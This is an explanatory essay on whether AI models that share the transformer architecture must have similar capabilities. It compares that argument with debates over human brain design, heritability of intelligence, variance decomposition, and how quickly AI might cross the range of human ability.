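# Does a shared architecture give AI systems similar capabilities? The argument and the analogy with human biology

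## What the inference from a shared architecture claims

The inference from a shared architecture is an argument from the common design of AI models to how similar their abilities are. Most of the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and their developers train them in broadly similar ways. Some people conclude that the models must have similar abilities, pointing out that human beings share one biology and can nearly all talk, plan and recognise faces. Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because people with nearly identical brains range from those who struggle with fractions to those who prove new theorems. Which of them is right depends on what "shared" and "similar" mean, and on the difference between what abilities depend on and what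 explains why they differ.

### A small network as an example

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. A very small one might predict the next letter of a text from the two letters before it. Counting the space, there are 27 symbols, so 54 numbers can describe the input, 27 for each of the two letters. In each set of 27, a one marks which letter it is and the rest are zeros. Each of ten "hidden units" then multiplies the 54 numbers by its own 54 weights, adds up the results plus one more weight, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Then 27 output units combine the ten hidden values in much the same way, and a last step turns their results into a probability for each possible next symbol.

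That description covers only the network's architecture, the fixed plan of its layers and connections. The architecture doesn't set the values of the weights, the numbers the network uses to compute its output from its input. This network has 847 weights, 550 on the way into the hidden units and 297 on the way to the output. If they are all zero, the network gives every symbol a probability of 1/27 whatever the input, so the architecture alone doesn't give it any real ability. But the architecture does limit what the network can do. No choice of weights lets it use the letter three places back, because that letter is not part of its input.

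The weights start out random, and training finds useful ones. In pretraining, a program runs the network over a large body of text and, after each pair of letters, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual next letter more probable. After "th", that letter is usually "e". Repeating this many times produces a base model. If the text is Finnish instead of English, the same architecture ends up with different values for its 847 weights, and is good at Finnish spelling and poor at English. In post-training, an engineer might train the base model further on a list of English village names, so that it invents new ones, or might have people score the invented names and adjust the weights to make high-scoring names more likely. The training pipeline consists of the data, the compute (the amount of calculation), pretraining and post-training.

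The starting weights and the order of the training text are random. A computer derives both from a single number, the seed, so a different seed leads to different weights. Networks with different weights can still have the same abilities. For example, the ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and if each unit's weights move with it, the network gives exactly the same output in all of them.

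Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another. A second network with twenty hidden units could learn from the 27 probabilities that the first network gives after "th", instead of from the letter that comes next in the text. It would copy much of the first network's behaviour, including its mistakes, despite having a different architecture.

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has billions of weights in dozens of layers. A transformer's distinguishing feature is attention. At each position in the text, this calculation scores how relevant the other available positions are and mixes in information from them accordingly. The limit is many thousands of tokens, compared with two letters for the toy network, but the architecture and weights play the same roles in both.

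### Four degrees of sameness

Two models can belong to the same broad family, have exactly the same configuration, descend from the same base model, or run on the same finished weights.

Models that share a broad architecture can still differ considerably. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines which internal parts of a model carry a given prediction. It covers twelve transformers from eight organisations, with between 124 million and 7 billion weights and three different rules for turning a unit's sum into its output. These models do have something in common. Removing the components that the method ranked highest changed the prediction in all twelve, while removing the same number at random seldom did. But the twelve belong to seven architecture families, and the share of a model that carries a single prediction falls from about 0.2% in GPT-2, released in 2019, to a few hundredths of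 a percent in the largest models.

Models of similar size can still differ in other ways. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes an experiment that shifts a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activity. The researchers chose four models of 7 or 8 billion weights from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen lines so that size would not be the main thing that varied. The four still differ in how they arrange attention, in how they cut text into tokens and in their post-training. The researchers worked out the directions separately for each model and did not try to transfer them between models.

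An exact configuration is a much stricter match. It requires the same number of layers, the same widths and the same connections, so that the weights of one model would fit into the other. Training runs that differ only in their seed or their data meet this standard. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats different sizes of Pythia, a suite of openly available transformers, as different architectures, though many writers would call them one. The paper tracks when a simple pattern of attention to the preceding token appears during training. The resulting trajectories correlate at 0.99 on average between two seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between two different sizes, so on this narrow measure a difference in size matters little.

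Models share a base model when developers give separate post-training to copies of one pretrained network. How much post-training changes a model is a separate question, and some researchers avoid it by studying only base models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) uses 23 base models and no finished ones because instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow requests) shifts the internal representations. Models with the same finished weights are copies. When a company serves one model to millions of users, the copies differ only in factors outside the weights, such as the prompt, the tools and the random choice among likely next tokens.

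The stricter kinds of sameness include the looser ones, so copies also share a base model, a configuration and a family. Models can also share a family and nothing stricter. As far as outsiders can tell, this is true of the leading models of rival companies, which mostly keep their exact configurations secret. Evidence that two copies act alike is therefore almost no evidence about whether GPT and Gemini do. Distillation is an exception to this ordering, since it can make two models alike even when they share no configuration and no weights.

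### Four senses of "similar capabilities"

Suppose three models take two tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Arithmetic | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Q | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| R | 95 | 55 | 75 |

P and Q have the same level of ability, since their averages are equal, but their profiles are opposite. P and R are at different levels but have the same profile, since each is 40 points better at arithmetic than at translation. It is therefore correct to say both that P is "about as capable as" Q and that it is "the same kind of model as" R.

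Two models can also make the same errors or different ones. If each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, their 40 failures may overlap completely or not at all. If the failures were unrelated, both models would fail on about 16 of the same questions. Anyone who uses one model to check another's work needs to know how much their failures overlap, which cannot be worked out from the scores alone.

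The remaining sense concerns representations, the patterns of internal activity with which networks encode their inputs. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* explains that a model represents a concept such as "dog" or "car" as a vector, a long list of numbers, and that researchers compare two models by the distances among many such vectors. If "dog" is nearer to "tree" than to "car" in both models, and thousands of similar relations also match, the representations are alike even though the individual numbers differ. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a growing body of research in which different models develop similar representations. Such a finding does not by itself show that the models have similar abilities.

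Two experiments show why that reading is unsafe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the representations of 14 language models on 800 problems using CKA, a standard similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. Trained models averaged 0.612. Untrained models, which have random weights and cannot solve any problems, averaged 0.864. Another similarity measure gave the same order. The paper attributes a substantial part of the similarity to architecture. A second experiment used four base models, all transformers, with accuracies from 28.1% to 62.9%. Their representations were most alike (0.962) on the problems all four got wrong and least alike (0.827) on those all four got right. So a shared architecture can produce similar representations without producing a shared ability.

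*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which models have different architectures but the same training text. It compares Pythia with Mamba and RWKV-4, which do not use attention and instead carry a running summary of the text forward. The models had to retrieve facts planted at various depths in long passages. The largest Pythia model in the comparison succeeded about 44% of the time when the fact came early and 45% when it came late. A Mamba model with 1.4 billion weights went from 6.5% for early facts to 32.6% for late ones, and RWKV-4 could hardly do the task. Across 74 pairs of models from different families, the pairs with more similar representations tended to have larger gaps in retrieval (a rank correlation of 0.48, or 0.30 after adjusting for size). The study covers only one skill and small models, with at most 3 billion weights, but it shows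 that similarity in one respect does not guarantee similarity in another.

### The premises

Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

1. The leading models share an architecture.
2. A model's abilities depend on its architecture.
3. The other things on which abilities depend (data, compute, post-training, seed) either vary little among these models or make little difference when they vary.
4. Therefore the leading models have similar abilities.

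People who make the argument in conversation usually leave out the premise about the other causes, although the argument depends mostly on it. Without that premise, the letter-guessing network is a counterexample, because the same architecture produced one network that spells English and another that spells Finnish.

James Betker, then at OpenAI, wrote in *The it in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that after training many generative models he had come to see their behaviour as a product of the data and nothing else. He reported that image generators with quite different architectures produce the same images when they have enough weights and training. If he is right, architecture is nearly irrelevant, and models are only as similar as their training data. Betker bases this on his experience and gives no measurements. The retrieval experiment with Pythia and Mamba also counts against the strongest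 form of his claim, because those models were trained on the same text and still failed differently. Betker could answer that they were too small or that their training was too short.

Although his view is exaggerated, it does imply that the conclusion of the inference may be true even if the reasoning is wrong. Developers draw on much of the same internet, copy one another's methods and sometimes train on the outputs of other models, any of which could make their models alike. The cause matters because, if the likeness comes from common data, a developer with unusual data could diverge from the rest without changing the architecture.

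These causes are hard to separate by observation alone. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architectural family predicted the alignment of representations better than the developer or the data source did. But it adds that architecture is correlated with the kind of data and tasks a model gets, and leaves the question open.

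A better-known result supports only part of the inference. A 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, quoted in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, found that performance "depends strongly on scale, weakly on model shape". A transformer's exact proportions therefore matter little, but two transformers of very different size or training compute should perform differently.

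The comparison with humans is meant to make up for the missing evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the biological part of the argument in 2008 in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. He argued that complicated organs need many genes that work together, so everyone in a sexually reproducing species has some version of these organs, and Einstein must have had "very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot". Those who use the comparison to argue that AI systems with a shared architecture have similar capabilities infer that, because humans share a design, their abilities fall within one range, which is narrow on any scale that includes other animals or possible machines.

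AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that human brains are very similar but rejects what people infer from this. It describes a yard full of rocket cars that look basically the same, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely get above a crawl. The smartest people may likewise be better instances of the common design rather than products of a better one. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* seeks to explain how what must be fairly small differences between people's brains lead to large differences in performance. On this reading of the comparison, machines, like people, can share an architecture and still have very unequal abilities.

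The two uses conflict less than they seem to. Two people chosen at random have similar abilities compared with a chimpanzee, but may differ greatly by the standards of a mathematics class. People can also have the same faculties even if those faculties work better in some people than in others. Nearly everyone has language, for example, but vocabularies differ widely. Tooby and Cosmides, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that humans share a universal design alongside genetic differences that make each person unique. A claim about similarity needs to specify an ability and a comparison group, and then becomes a claim about variance in that ability.

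### How much of the variation belongs to architecture

Take a population of models and a test. Let C be the score of a model drawn at random, standing for its capability, and A its architecture. The variance of C is the square of its standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread around the average. The law of total variance divides it exactly:

Var(C) = Var(E[C|A]) + E[Var(C|A)]

E[C|A] is the average score of the models with a given architecture, so Var(E[C|A]), the variance between architectures, measures how far apart these averages are. Var(C|A) is the variance in scores among models with the same architecture, and E[Var(C|A)], the variance within architectures, is its average over all architectures, weighted by how common each one is.

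Suppose two equally common architectures have models whose scores average 60 and 64, with a standard deviation of 10 within each architecture. Each average is 2 points from the overall average of 62, so the variance between architectures is 2² = 4. The variance within them is 10² = 100, so architecture accounts for 4/104, or about 4%, of the total variance. If the scores within each architecture follow a bell curve, a random model from the better architecture beats a random model from the worse one only about 61% of the time.

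If every developer then adopts the better architecture, the variance between architectures drops to zero, but the standard deviation of the whole population only falls from 10.2 to 10. The models differ from one another almost as much as before, even though they now all share one architecture.

Other numbers give the opposite result. With averages of 40 and 84 and an SD of 3 within each architecture, the variance between architectures is 484 and the variance within them is 9, so architecture accounts for 98% of the total. If every system switched to one design, the SD would fall from 22.2 to 3, and the inference would be a good one. Whether the inference is good therefore depends on the size of the variance within an architecture, which can only be found by measurement.

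A shared architecture can even widen the spread in capabilities. Suppose two equally common architectures have the same average, but one has a standard deviation (SD) of 5 and the other has an SD of 15. The variance of the whole population is the mean of 25 and 225, which is 125, so its SD is 11.2. If everyone switches to the more variable architecture, the SD rises to 15.

If the developers who use the better architecture also spend more on compute, the 4-point difference between the averages includes the effect of that compute, and the formula still counts that effect as part of architecture's share. The example also concerns levels. For profiles, C has to stand for something like a model's arithmetic score minus its translation score, and the shares may be quite different.

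### Depending on a factor and varying with it

When every member of a group has the same architecture, E[C|A] is a single number with zero variance, so the architecture explains none of the variation in the group. Every member may still need it. Without their attention layers, none of the transformers in use could write a coherent paragraph, but having attention layers doesn't distinguish a strong transformer from a weak one, because they all have them.

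The geneticist Richard Lewontin addressed this confusion for genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. He points out that genes may account for little of the variation in a trait either because they have little effect on it or because they have a strong effect but everyone in the population carries the same versions. An analysis of variance gives the same result in both cases. If architecture accounts for little of the variation in capabilities among today's models, the same two explanations are possible, so the low share is not evidence that architecture does not matter.

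A single model's ability also can't be divided into a fraction that comes from its architecture and a fraction that comes from its data. Lewontin uses the comparison of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each has laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, comparing the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar doesn't show who contributed more. Architecture and data contribute to a trained network in this second way. The 4% in the example is a share of the differences among models and can't be converted into a share of any one model's ability.

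The share also applies only to one population at one time. If the averages stay at 60 and 64 and the SD at 10, but nine models in ten use the better architecture, the variance between architectures falls from 4 to 1.44 and its share of the total from about 4% to 1.4%, although neither architecture has changed. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) goes further and argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring a factor's causal importance even for whole populations, where it at least makes sense to ask which factor is responsible for more of the variation.

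If we treat the brain design that all humans share as their architecture, humans have only one. The variance between architectures is therefore zero, and every difference in ability between people counts as variance within an architecture. Data on people can show how large that variance is for human brains, but not what a different design would have done.

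## What human brains share and how people differ

People differ in their genes, so it isn't obvious that they all have the same brain design. The best-known argument that they do is based on how sexual reproduction mixes genes. Even if this argument is right, it doesn't show how much people differ in ability. Researchers have measured these differences with tests and looked for their causes by studying twins, DNA and brain scans.

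### Why complex organs are nearly universal

Tooby and Cosmides, who published the argument in 1990, begin by comparing a complicated organ to a car engine, whose parts have to fit together. The colour of the radiator hose makes no difference, and a part that works slightly better or worse only changes how well the engine runs. But a part with a very different design stops the engine, unless the parts around it change to match.

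Tooby and Cosmides argue that the brain's systems for seeing and for using language have many interdependent parts, as hearts and livers do. Building such a complex organ takes hundreds or thousands of genes. Suppose half of a population had the genes for one design of eye and the other half had the genes for a very different one. Each parent passes a random half of its genes to each child, so after a few generations of intermarriage nearly everyone would have a mixture of the two sets rather than a complete set of either. The genes for a complex organ can therefore work together reliably only if nearly everyone has all of them.

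In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky imagines an organ that needs six genes, each carried by 10% of the population. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in a million has all six. If the organ needed 100 genes, each gene would have to be nearly universal for most people to have the organ. When 99% of people carry each gene, only about 37% have the full set, and when 99.9% carry each gene, about 90% do.

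Men and women have different organs, but both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs. A gene on the Y chromosome determines which design develops in humans, while the temperature of the eggs determines it in alligators. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that one species can contain several designs, as long as each member has the genes for all of them and a simple switch selects which genes are active.

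Yudkowsky's version of the argument concerns the order in which genes spread. Suppose gene B is useful only to individuals who also have gene A. If a fraction *p* of the population has A, B's average advantage is *p* times its full advantage. When one individual in a hundred has A, natural selection hardly favours B. Once A is common, B can spread, followed by a gene C that depends on both. An organ gains its parts this way, one gene at a time, with each gene becoming common before the next can spread.

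Yudkowsky infers that there can't be a hidden minority of people with complicated mental machinery that the rest of us lack. Everyone has a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, feels joy, and makes plans using abstractions. On this view, Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common gene variants that happened to work well together. Yudkowsky compares these variants to slightly smoother feathers on a bird's wing, and says each of Einstein's children would have inherited only about half of the variants.

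A commenter on the essay objected that gene A needn't be nearly universal before gene B can spread. If 20% of the population has A, and B does no harm without it, B still has a fifth of its full advantage, which may be enough. This is correct, but if A is useful too, both genes go on spreading until nearly everyone has them. The objection therefore affects the conclusion only where something keeps A at 20%.

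Another possible exception is a group of genes that sit close together on a chromosome, since parents usually pass these on together. Tooby and Cosmides accept that this can happen with a very small number of genes, but they say nobody has observed it with 20 or more genes that work together, and they do not expect anyone to.

The philosopher Brigandt, in *Human Cognitive Diversity* (2025), objects to the idea of a single best mental design. Natural selection can keep several patterns of behaviour in one population, as with the three kinds of male sunfish. It can also favour the ability to adjust to circumstances, which makes people more varied. Both points are sound, but they challenge the idea of uniform behaviour more than the idea of shared mental machinery. Tooby and Cosmides also expect people to behave differently in different circumstances. They deny only that the alternative behaviours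 can depend on large sets of genes that only some people have.

### Small changes to a shared design

*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Kaj Sotala, 2010) challenges Yudkowsky's conclusion on different grounds, using an argument from *The 10,000 Year Explosion* by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the last 50,000 years or so, but they argue that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. Much of their book applies this to differences between populations, which is a separate and much disputed matter. The general point that a small genetic change can make a large difference to what a mind does also applies to individuals.

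Dogs are one of the book's main examples. They descend from wolves that people domesticated about 15,000 years ago, and most of today's breeds are at most a couple of centuries old. According to figures Sotala repeats, a Border collie learns a new command after about 5 repetitions and then obeys it 95% of the time, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100 repetitions to obey it 25% of the time. If that is roughly right, breeders produced a very large difference in trainability in far too little time for a new organ to evolve.

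But breeders choose which dogs mate, which preserves combinations of genes that ordinary mating would break up. One commenter pointed out that stray and mongrel dogs resemble one another much more than pedigree dogs do. Dogs therefore show how much small changes to one design can add up to, but not how much people differ.

The usual reply to Sotala is that universal machinery still allows differences of quantity. Tooby and Cosmides had already made this point, noting that no two stomachs have exactly the same size or shape, though all have the same basic design. Similarly, if everyone has a mechanism that controls aggression, some people may still have a lower threshold for anger, and the difference may be genetic. They expect such variation in nearly every feature of the mind, including talents, verbal skills and memory. They compare it to the differences that would arise if people started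 out identical and each then received 10,000 microscopic brain lesions in random places, plus a few larger ones.

Tooby and Cosmides also explain why so much genetic variation exists even though natural selection tends to replace worse variants with better ones. Parasites adapt to the proteins that are most common in their hosts, so rare proteins protect the people who have them. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one made of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The rooms are the same, but termites can eat only the wooden house. On this theory, many mental differences are side effects of variation that evolved to protect against disease. New harmful mutations cause further differences.

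This reply answers Sotala, but it also limits what the recombination argument can prove, because the argument supports a common list of faculties without showing how much people differ in any of them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used pity as an example. Nearly everyone can feel it, but people feel very different amounts, so knowing that the capacity is universal doesn't tell us how much pity to expect from any one person. The same is true of reasoning and memory.

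### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) report in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* that Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904, and that John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies and found it in all of them. Because the scores rise and fall together, a single statistical dimension, the general factor, can account for much of the variation. Psychologists call this factor *g* in humans.

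In a varied set of tests, *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variance in scores. Some of the rest comes from narrower abilities, such as memory or speed, that affect several similar tests. The remainder comes from skills specific to one test, measurement error, and whether the person was having a good or bad day.

Even if *g* accounts for 40% of the variance on each test, a person can do much better on some tests than on others. The correlation between *g* and a test score would be the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63. Someone two SDs above average in *g*, which puts them in the top 2 or 3%, will on average score 1.26 SDs above the mean on a given test. But if scores follow a bell curve, they still have about a 5% chance of scoring below average on it. People high in *g* are usually good at most things the tests measure, but few are equally good at all of them.

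The cause of *g* is unclear. It may reflect a single property of the brain, but the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could all correlate without any general ability. This could happen, for example, if each test used many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. Still, *g* doesn't depend only on the choice of tests. Deary and colleagues note that when the same people take two different sets of tests, the two general factors correlate highly. People's relative positions are also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and at about 80.

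Like architecture's share of the variance, *g* describes differences within a population, so it would vanish if everyone had the same scores.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic differences among its members. If C is a person's score and G is their full set of genes, and if people's genes are unrelated to their environments, it is

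H² = Var(E[C|G]) / Var(C)

This is the same formula as the one for architecture's share of the variance, with genes in place of architecture. Twin studies usually estimate a slightly narrower quantity, h², which includes only genetic effects that add together.

Genes that everyone shares explain none of the variation among people, just as an architecture that every model shares explains none of the variation among models. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of having two legs, a trait that people inherit but that has a heritability of zero. The genes for the common brain design likewise contribute nothing to the heritability of intelligence, so intelligence can be highly heritable even though people share that design.

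Twins make it possible to estimate heritability without identifying any of the genes. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variation, like other siblings. Both kinds usually grow up together. Let c² be the share of the variance that comes from surroundings that make twins alike, such as the family home. In the simplest model the correlations between twins' scores are then

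r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling the result gives h² = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal)).

Suppose the correlation is 0.80 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins (invented figures). Heritability is then twice the difference, or 50%. The shared environment accounts for another 30% of the variance, which is the rest of the identical twins' 0.80 correlation. The remaining 20% comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

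The method assumes that identical twins do not share more of the environmental influences on their scores than fraternal twins do. If more similar treatment accounts for 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation in this example, the true heritability is 40%. The formula underestimates heritability when people marry partners with similar scores, because their fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic variation.

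Deary and colleagues report that genetic differences account for about 50% of the variance in intelligence test scores across studies of all ages. Some studies of children find 20 to 30%, while the figure for adults can reach 70% or slightly more. A common explanation for the rise is that adults have more choice over how they spend their time, so small genetic differences in ability or interest lead them into increasingly different environments.

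IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so two random people differ by about 17 points on average. Two people with the same genes but unrelated environments would differ by about 12 points if heritability is 50%, and by about 9 if it is 70%. These figures include measurement error, but people with identical genes can still get clearly different scores, even though they have more in common than the brain design all humans share.

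### Many genes with small effects

Researchers can also estimate heritability from the DNA of people who aren't close relatives. They compare hundreds of thousands of places where single letters of DNA commonly differ, and test whether people who are slightly more alike genetically also have slightly more similar scores. This gives a heritability of about 20 to 30%, which is lower than estimates from twins, probably because the method is poor at detecting the effects of rarer variants. In a large study that included families, an analysis that also used the similarity between relatives gave an estimate about as high as those from twins.

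Relatives share more than DNA, however. Parents' genes can affect how they bring up their children, so even genes that a child did not inherit can influence the child's score. Deary and colleagues warn that the family analysis can't separate this indirect effect from the direct effect of a person's own genes. Comparing siblings helps, because they have the same parents and chance decides which half of each parent's genes each sibling gets. If the sibling with more of the variants linked to high scores also tends to score higher, the parents' genes can't explain the difference.

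Geneticists have found many variants associated with intelligence, nearly all with very small effects. Some of the same variants are associated with different cognitive abilities. In an analysis of seven tests, a general genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, with a range of 9% to 95% for single tests. Researchers mostly don't know how the variants affect the brain.

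A simple model shows how small genetic effects can add up to large differences. Suppose 1,000 genes affect intelligence, and each has two equally common versions, one of which raises the score slightly. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so a person has 2,000 chances to get the better version. The average person has 1,000 better copies, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone three standard deviations above average, roughly one person in 740, has about 1,067, which is 53% of the 2,000 copies compared with 50% for the average person.

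If heritability is 50%, each better copy in this model adds about half an IQ point, and the extra 67 copies add about 32 points. Real variants differ in frequency and effect, but the model shows how someone can be exceptional without any rare gene or any machinery that other people lack. It also fits what Yudkowsky says about Einstein's children, who would be unlikely to inherit the whole favourable combination.

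### Brain size and test scores

People also differ in brain size. The first study to compare brain scans with IQ found a correlation of 0.51 in healthy men, which would mean that brain volume accounts for about a quarter of the variance in IQ. Larger studies have found a weaker relationship. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24.

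Earlier reviewers had reported different correlations, from 0.24 to 0.33, partly because they included different studies and corrected for different errors. To see how much such choices matter, Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis under many reasonable sets of rules. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but three quarters were no higher than 0.26. The researchers also found signs that selective reporting had somewhat inflated the correlation.

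A single large sample avoids some of the problems of combining many small studies. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used brain scans from a large health study of British volunteers and estimated *g* from four different tests. Among 18,426 people, total brain volume and *g* had a correlation of 0.276 (95% confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300). This is slightly above the 2022 average and well within the range reported that year. Using *g* instead of single test scores may explain part of the difference, since Pietschnig and colleagues also found stronger correlations for tests that measure *g* well.

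The relationship is therefore real but modest. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has an expected IQ only 3.6 points above average, and of two random people, the one with the larger brain has the higher score about 58% of the time. The correlation also does not prove that the extra volume causes the higher scores, since good childhood nutrition, for example, might increase both.

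### Schooling, practice and change

Children with higher test scores tend to stay in school longer, and longer schooling probably also raises scores, though Deary and colleagues describe this second effect as small. Their judgement concerns general intelligence, and teaching can matter much more for particular skills. Nobody can solve a quadratic equation or read a page of Finnish without having learned how, however high their general intelligence. A person's genes may affect how quickly they learn algebra, but they still have to study it.

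Practising a test can raise a person's score on it without improving their general ability by the same amount. Someone who spends months memorising strings of digits will probably get much better at it, but has little reason to expect an equal improvement in vocabulary or visual puzzles. Age also affects some abilities more than others. Vocabulary and general knowledge stay relatively stable from young adulthood into old age, while processing speed and abstract reasoning start to decline in young or middle adulthood.

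High heritability doesn't mean that an ability is fixed, since a change that affects everyone equally can leave heritability unchanged. If better schools raised every child's IQ score by 15 points, the variance and the heritability would both stay the same. Average scores did similarly rise across generations during the middle half of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The causes remain unclear, but the increase was too fast for genetic change to plausibly explain it. James Flynn, the researcher for whom the effect is named, stressed that the rise doesn't alter the heritability of scores among people of the same generation.

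Heritability can rise because conditions have improved. With a standard deviation of 15, the variance of IQ is 225, and at a heritability of 50% genes and environment each account for 112.5 of it. If a country halved the environmental part by making its schools and homes more equal, the total variance would fall to about 169 and heritability would rise to 67%, although the genes would have the same effects.

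A strong genetic effect may also disappear when the environment changes. People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, can't properly break down one of the building blocks of protein, and without treatment most develop severe intellectual disabilities. A special diet started soon after birth prevents most of the damage, though it doesn't change the children's genes.

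## What differences between people imply for AI crossing the human range

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that all human brains share a design, so the least and the most able people have almost the same brain. They conclude that the range of human ability must be narrow and that AI will cross it quickly.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky contrasts two scales of intelligence. He says other people use a scale with the village idiot near the bottom and Einstein at the top. On his own scale, the gaps from a mouse to a chimpanzee and from a chimpanzee to the village idiot are large, and Einstein is only slightly above the village idiot. Bostrom compares AI to a train that rushes through the station of human ability without slowing down. If they are right, AI systems will not spend many years being good enough to hold a job but not good enough to be promoted.

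AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes a narrow range of performance from a narrow range of development effort, which is how hard it is to build a machine at each level. The forecast of how quickly AI will cross the human range depends on development effort. Even if Einstein performs far better than the village idiot, a developer who has matched the village idiot might need little extra work to match Einstein. A small gap in performance could also take a lot of work to close.

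### Better designs and better instances

Katja Grace of AI Impacts rejected the argument in 2015. To show where she thinks it goes wrong, she imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. If one of the slow cars has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic can repair it in an afternoon, and it will then do hundreds of miles per hour. An inventor whose first car is just as slow may need two centuries of engineering to reach that speed. Unlike the inventor's car, the broken one already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs.

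By the same reasoning, a person with a severe cognitive impairment has nearly all of the design that makes other people clever, while a robot with the same test score may have very little of it. So building a robot that matches the least able people doesn't show that it would be easy to build one that matches the most able.

Grace's most extreme example is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI systems surpassed dead people in ability long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that they would soon surpass living people. A reader objected that dead brains lack the most important thing, the movement of electrical impulses. Grace agreed that this matters and said it supported her point, because it shows that brains can have similar structures and still differ in important ways. She said the same may be true of the brains of more and less able people.

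She also gives a reason to expect large differences between people no matter how hard the brain is to improve. Children are born with new mutations, and a random change to a complicated organ usually makes it worse. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but slowly, so some are always present.

Some invented numbers show how this produces a spread in ability. Suppose each child has on average one new mutation that harms the brain, and each such mutation a person carries lowers their expected number of children by 1%. Mutations accumulate until selection removes one per person per generation, which happens when the average person carries 100. If mutations are distributed at random, the number each person carries has a standard deviation of about 10. If each mutation lowers IQ by one point, together they produce a standard deviation of about 10 IQ points. This spread depends on the mutation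 rate, the strength of selection and the harm each mutation does, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so a developer can't use the spread to estimate that difficulty.

Grace allows that the spread would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. She also doesn't claim to know that mutations explain the differences. Common gene variants account for 20 to 30% of the variance in test scores, so new and rare mutations can't be the whole explanation. But a wide range of ability is evidence about design only if it would otherwise be surprising, and it isn't very surprising as long as there is a fair chance that mutations alone could produce it.

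Other facts about people would be more useful. AI Impacts suggests that if new structural improvements to the brain were quickly raising human intelligence, such improvements would probably be easy to find. If people became much smarter when their brains used more energy for thinking, that would suggest large returns from scaling up machines.

One reader of Grace's essay defended a fast crossing by comparing humans with other mammals. The reader argued that evolution had probably put little pressure on mammals to become more intelligent before humans appeared, so the human mind can't contain much design that other mammals lack. The reader guessed that at least one chimpanzee in 10,000 could match a person with an IQ of 70 on a test of abstract patterns. Grace replied that if the human range is wide, getting from a chimpanzee to Einstein could still take a while. But she accepted that if selection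 had been weak, the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human should be fairly small, because that difference seems to come from design. The comparison between species is therefore relevant to the forecast in a way that comparing people isn't.

Grace and the reader disagreed about whether selection had been weak. The reader thought general intelligence was of little use to an animal until it was near the human level. Grace answered that such a trait should be either absent or well developed, as flight is, but animals seem to have many degrees of intelligence.

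Another reader asked whether computers might quickly become better instances of one design. Grace thought this unlikely. A broken instance can be fixed quickly when someone already has a good design, but the best AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed so far. It would be strange for developers to have a good design and only broken instances of it.

The history of the transformer counts partly against this answer. The design dates from 2017, and developers have since made far more capable models from it, largely by training bigger versions on more data. So at first they did have a good design with only weak instances. But making better instances took enormous amounts of compute and many improvements in method, rather than a quick repair of some defect in the early models.

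### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts also disputes that people perform similarly. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. William Shockley reported in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Some claim a similar ratio for programmers, though others dispute it. These comparisons leave out everyone who never became a scientist, a programmer or a mathematics student, so the range across the whole population should be wider.

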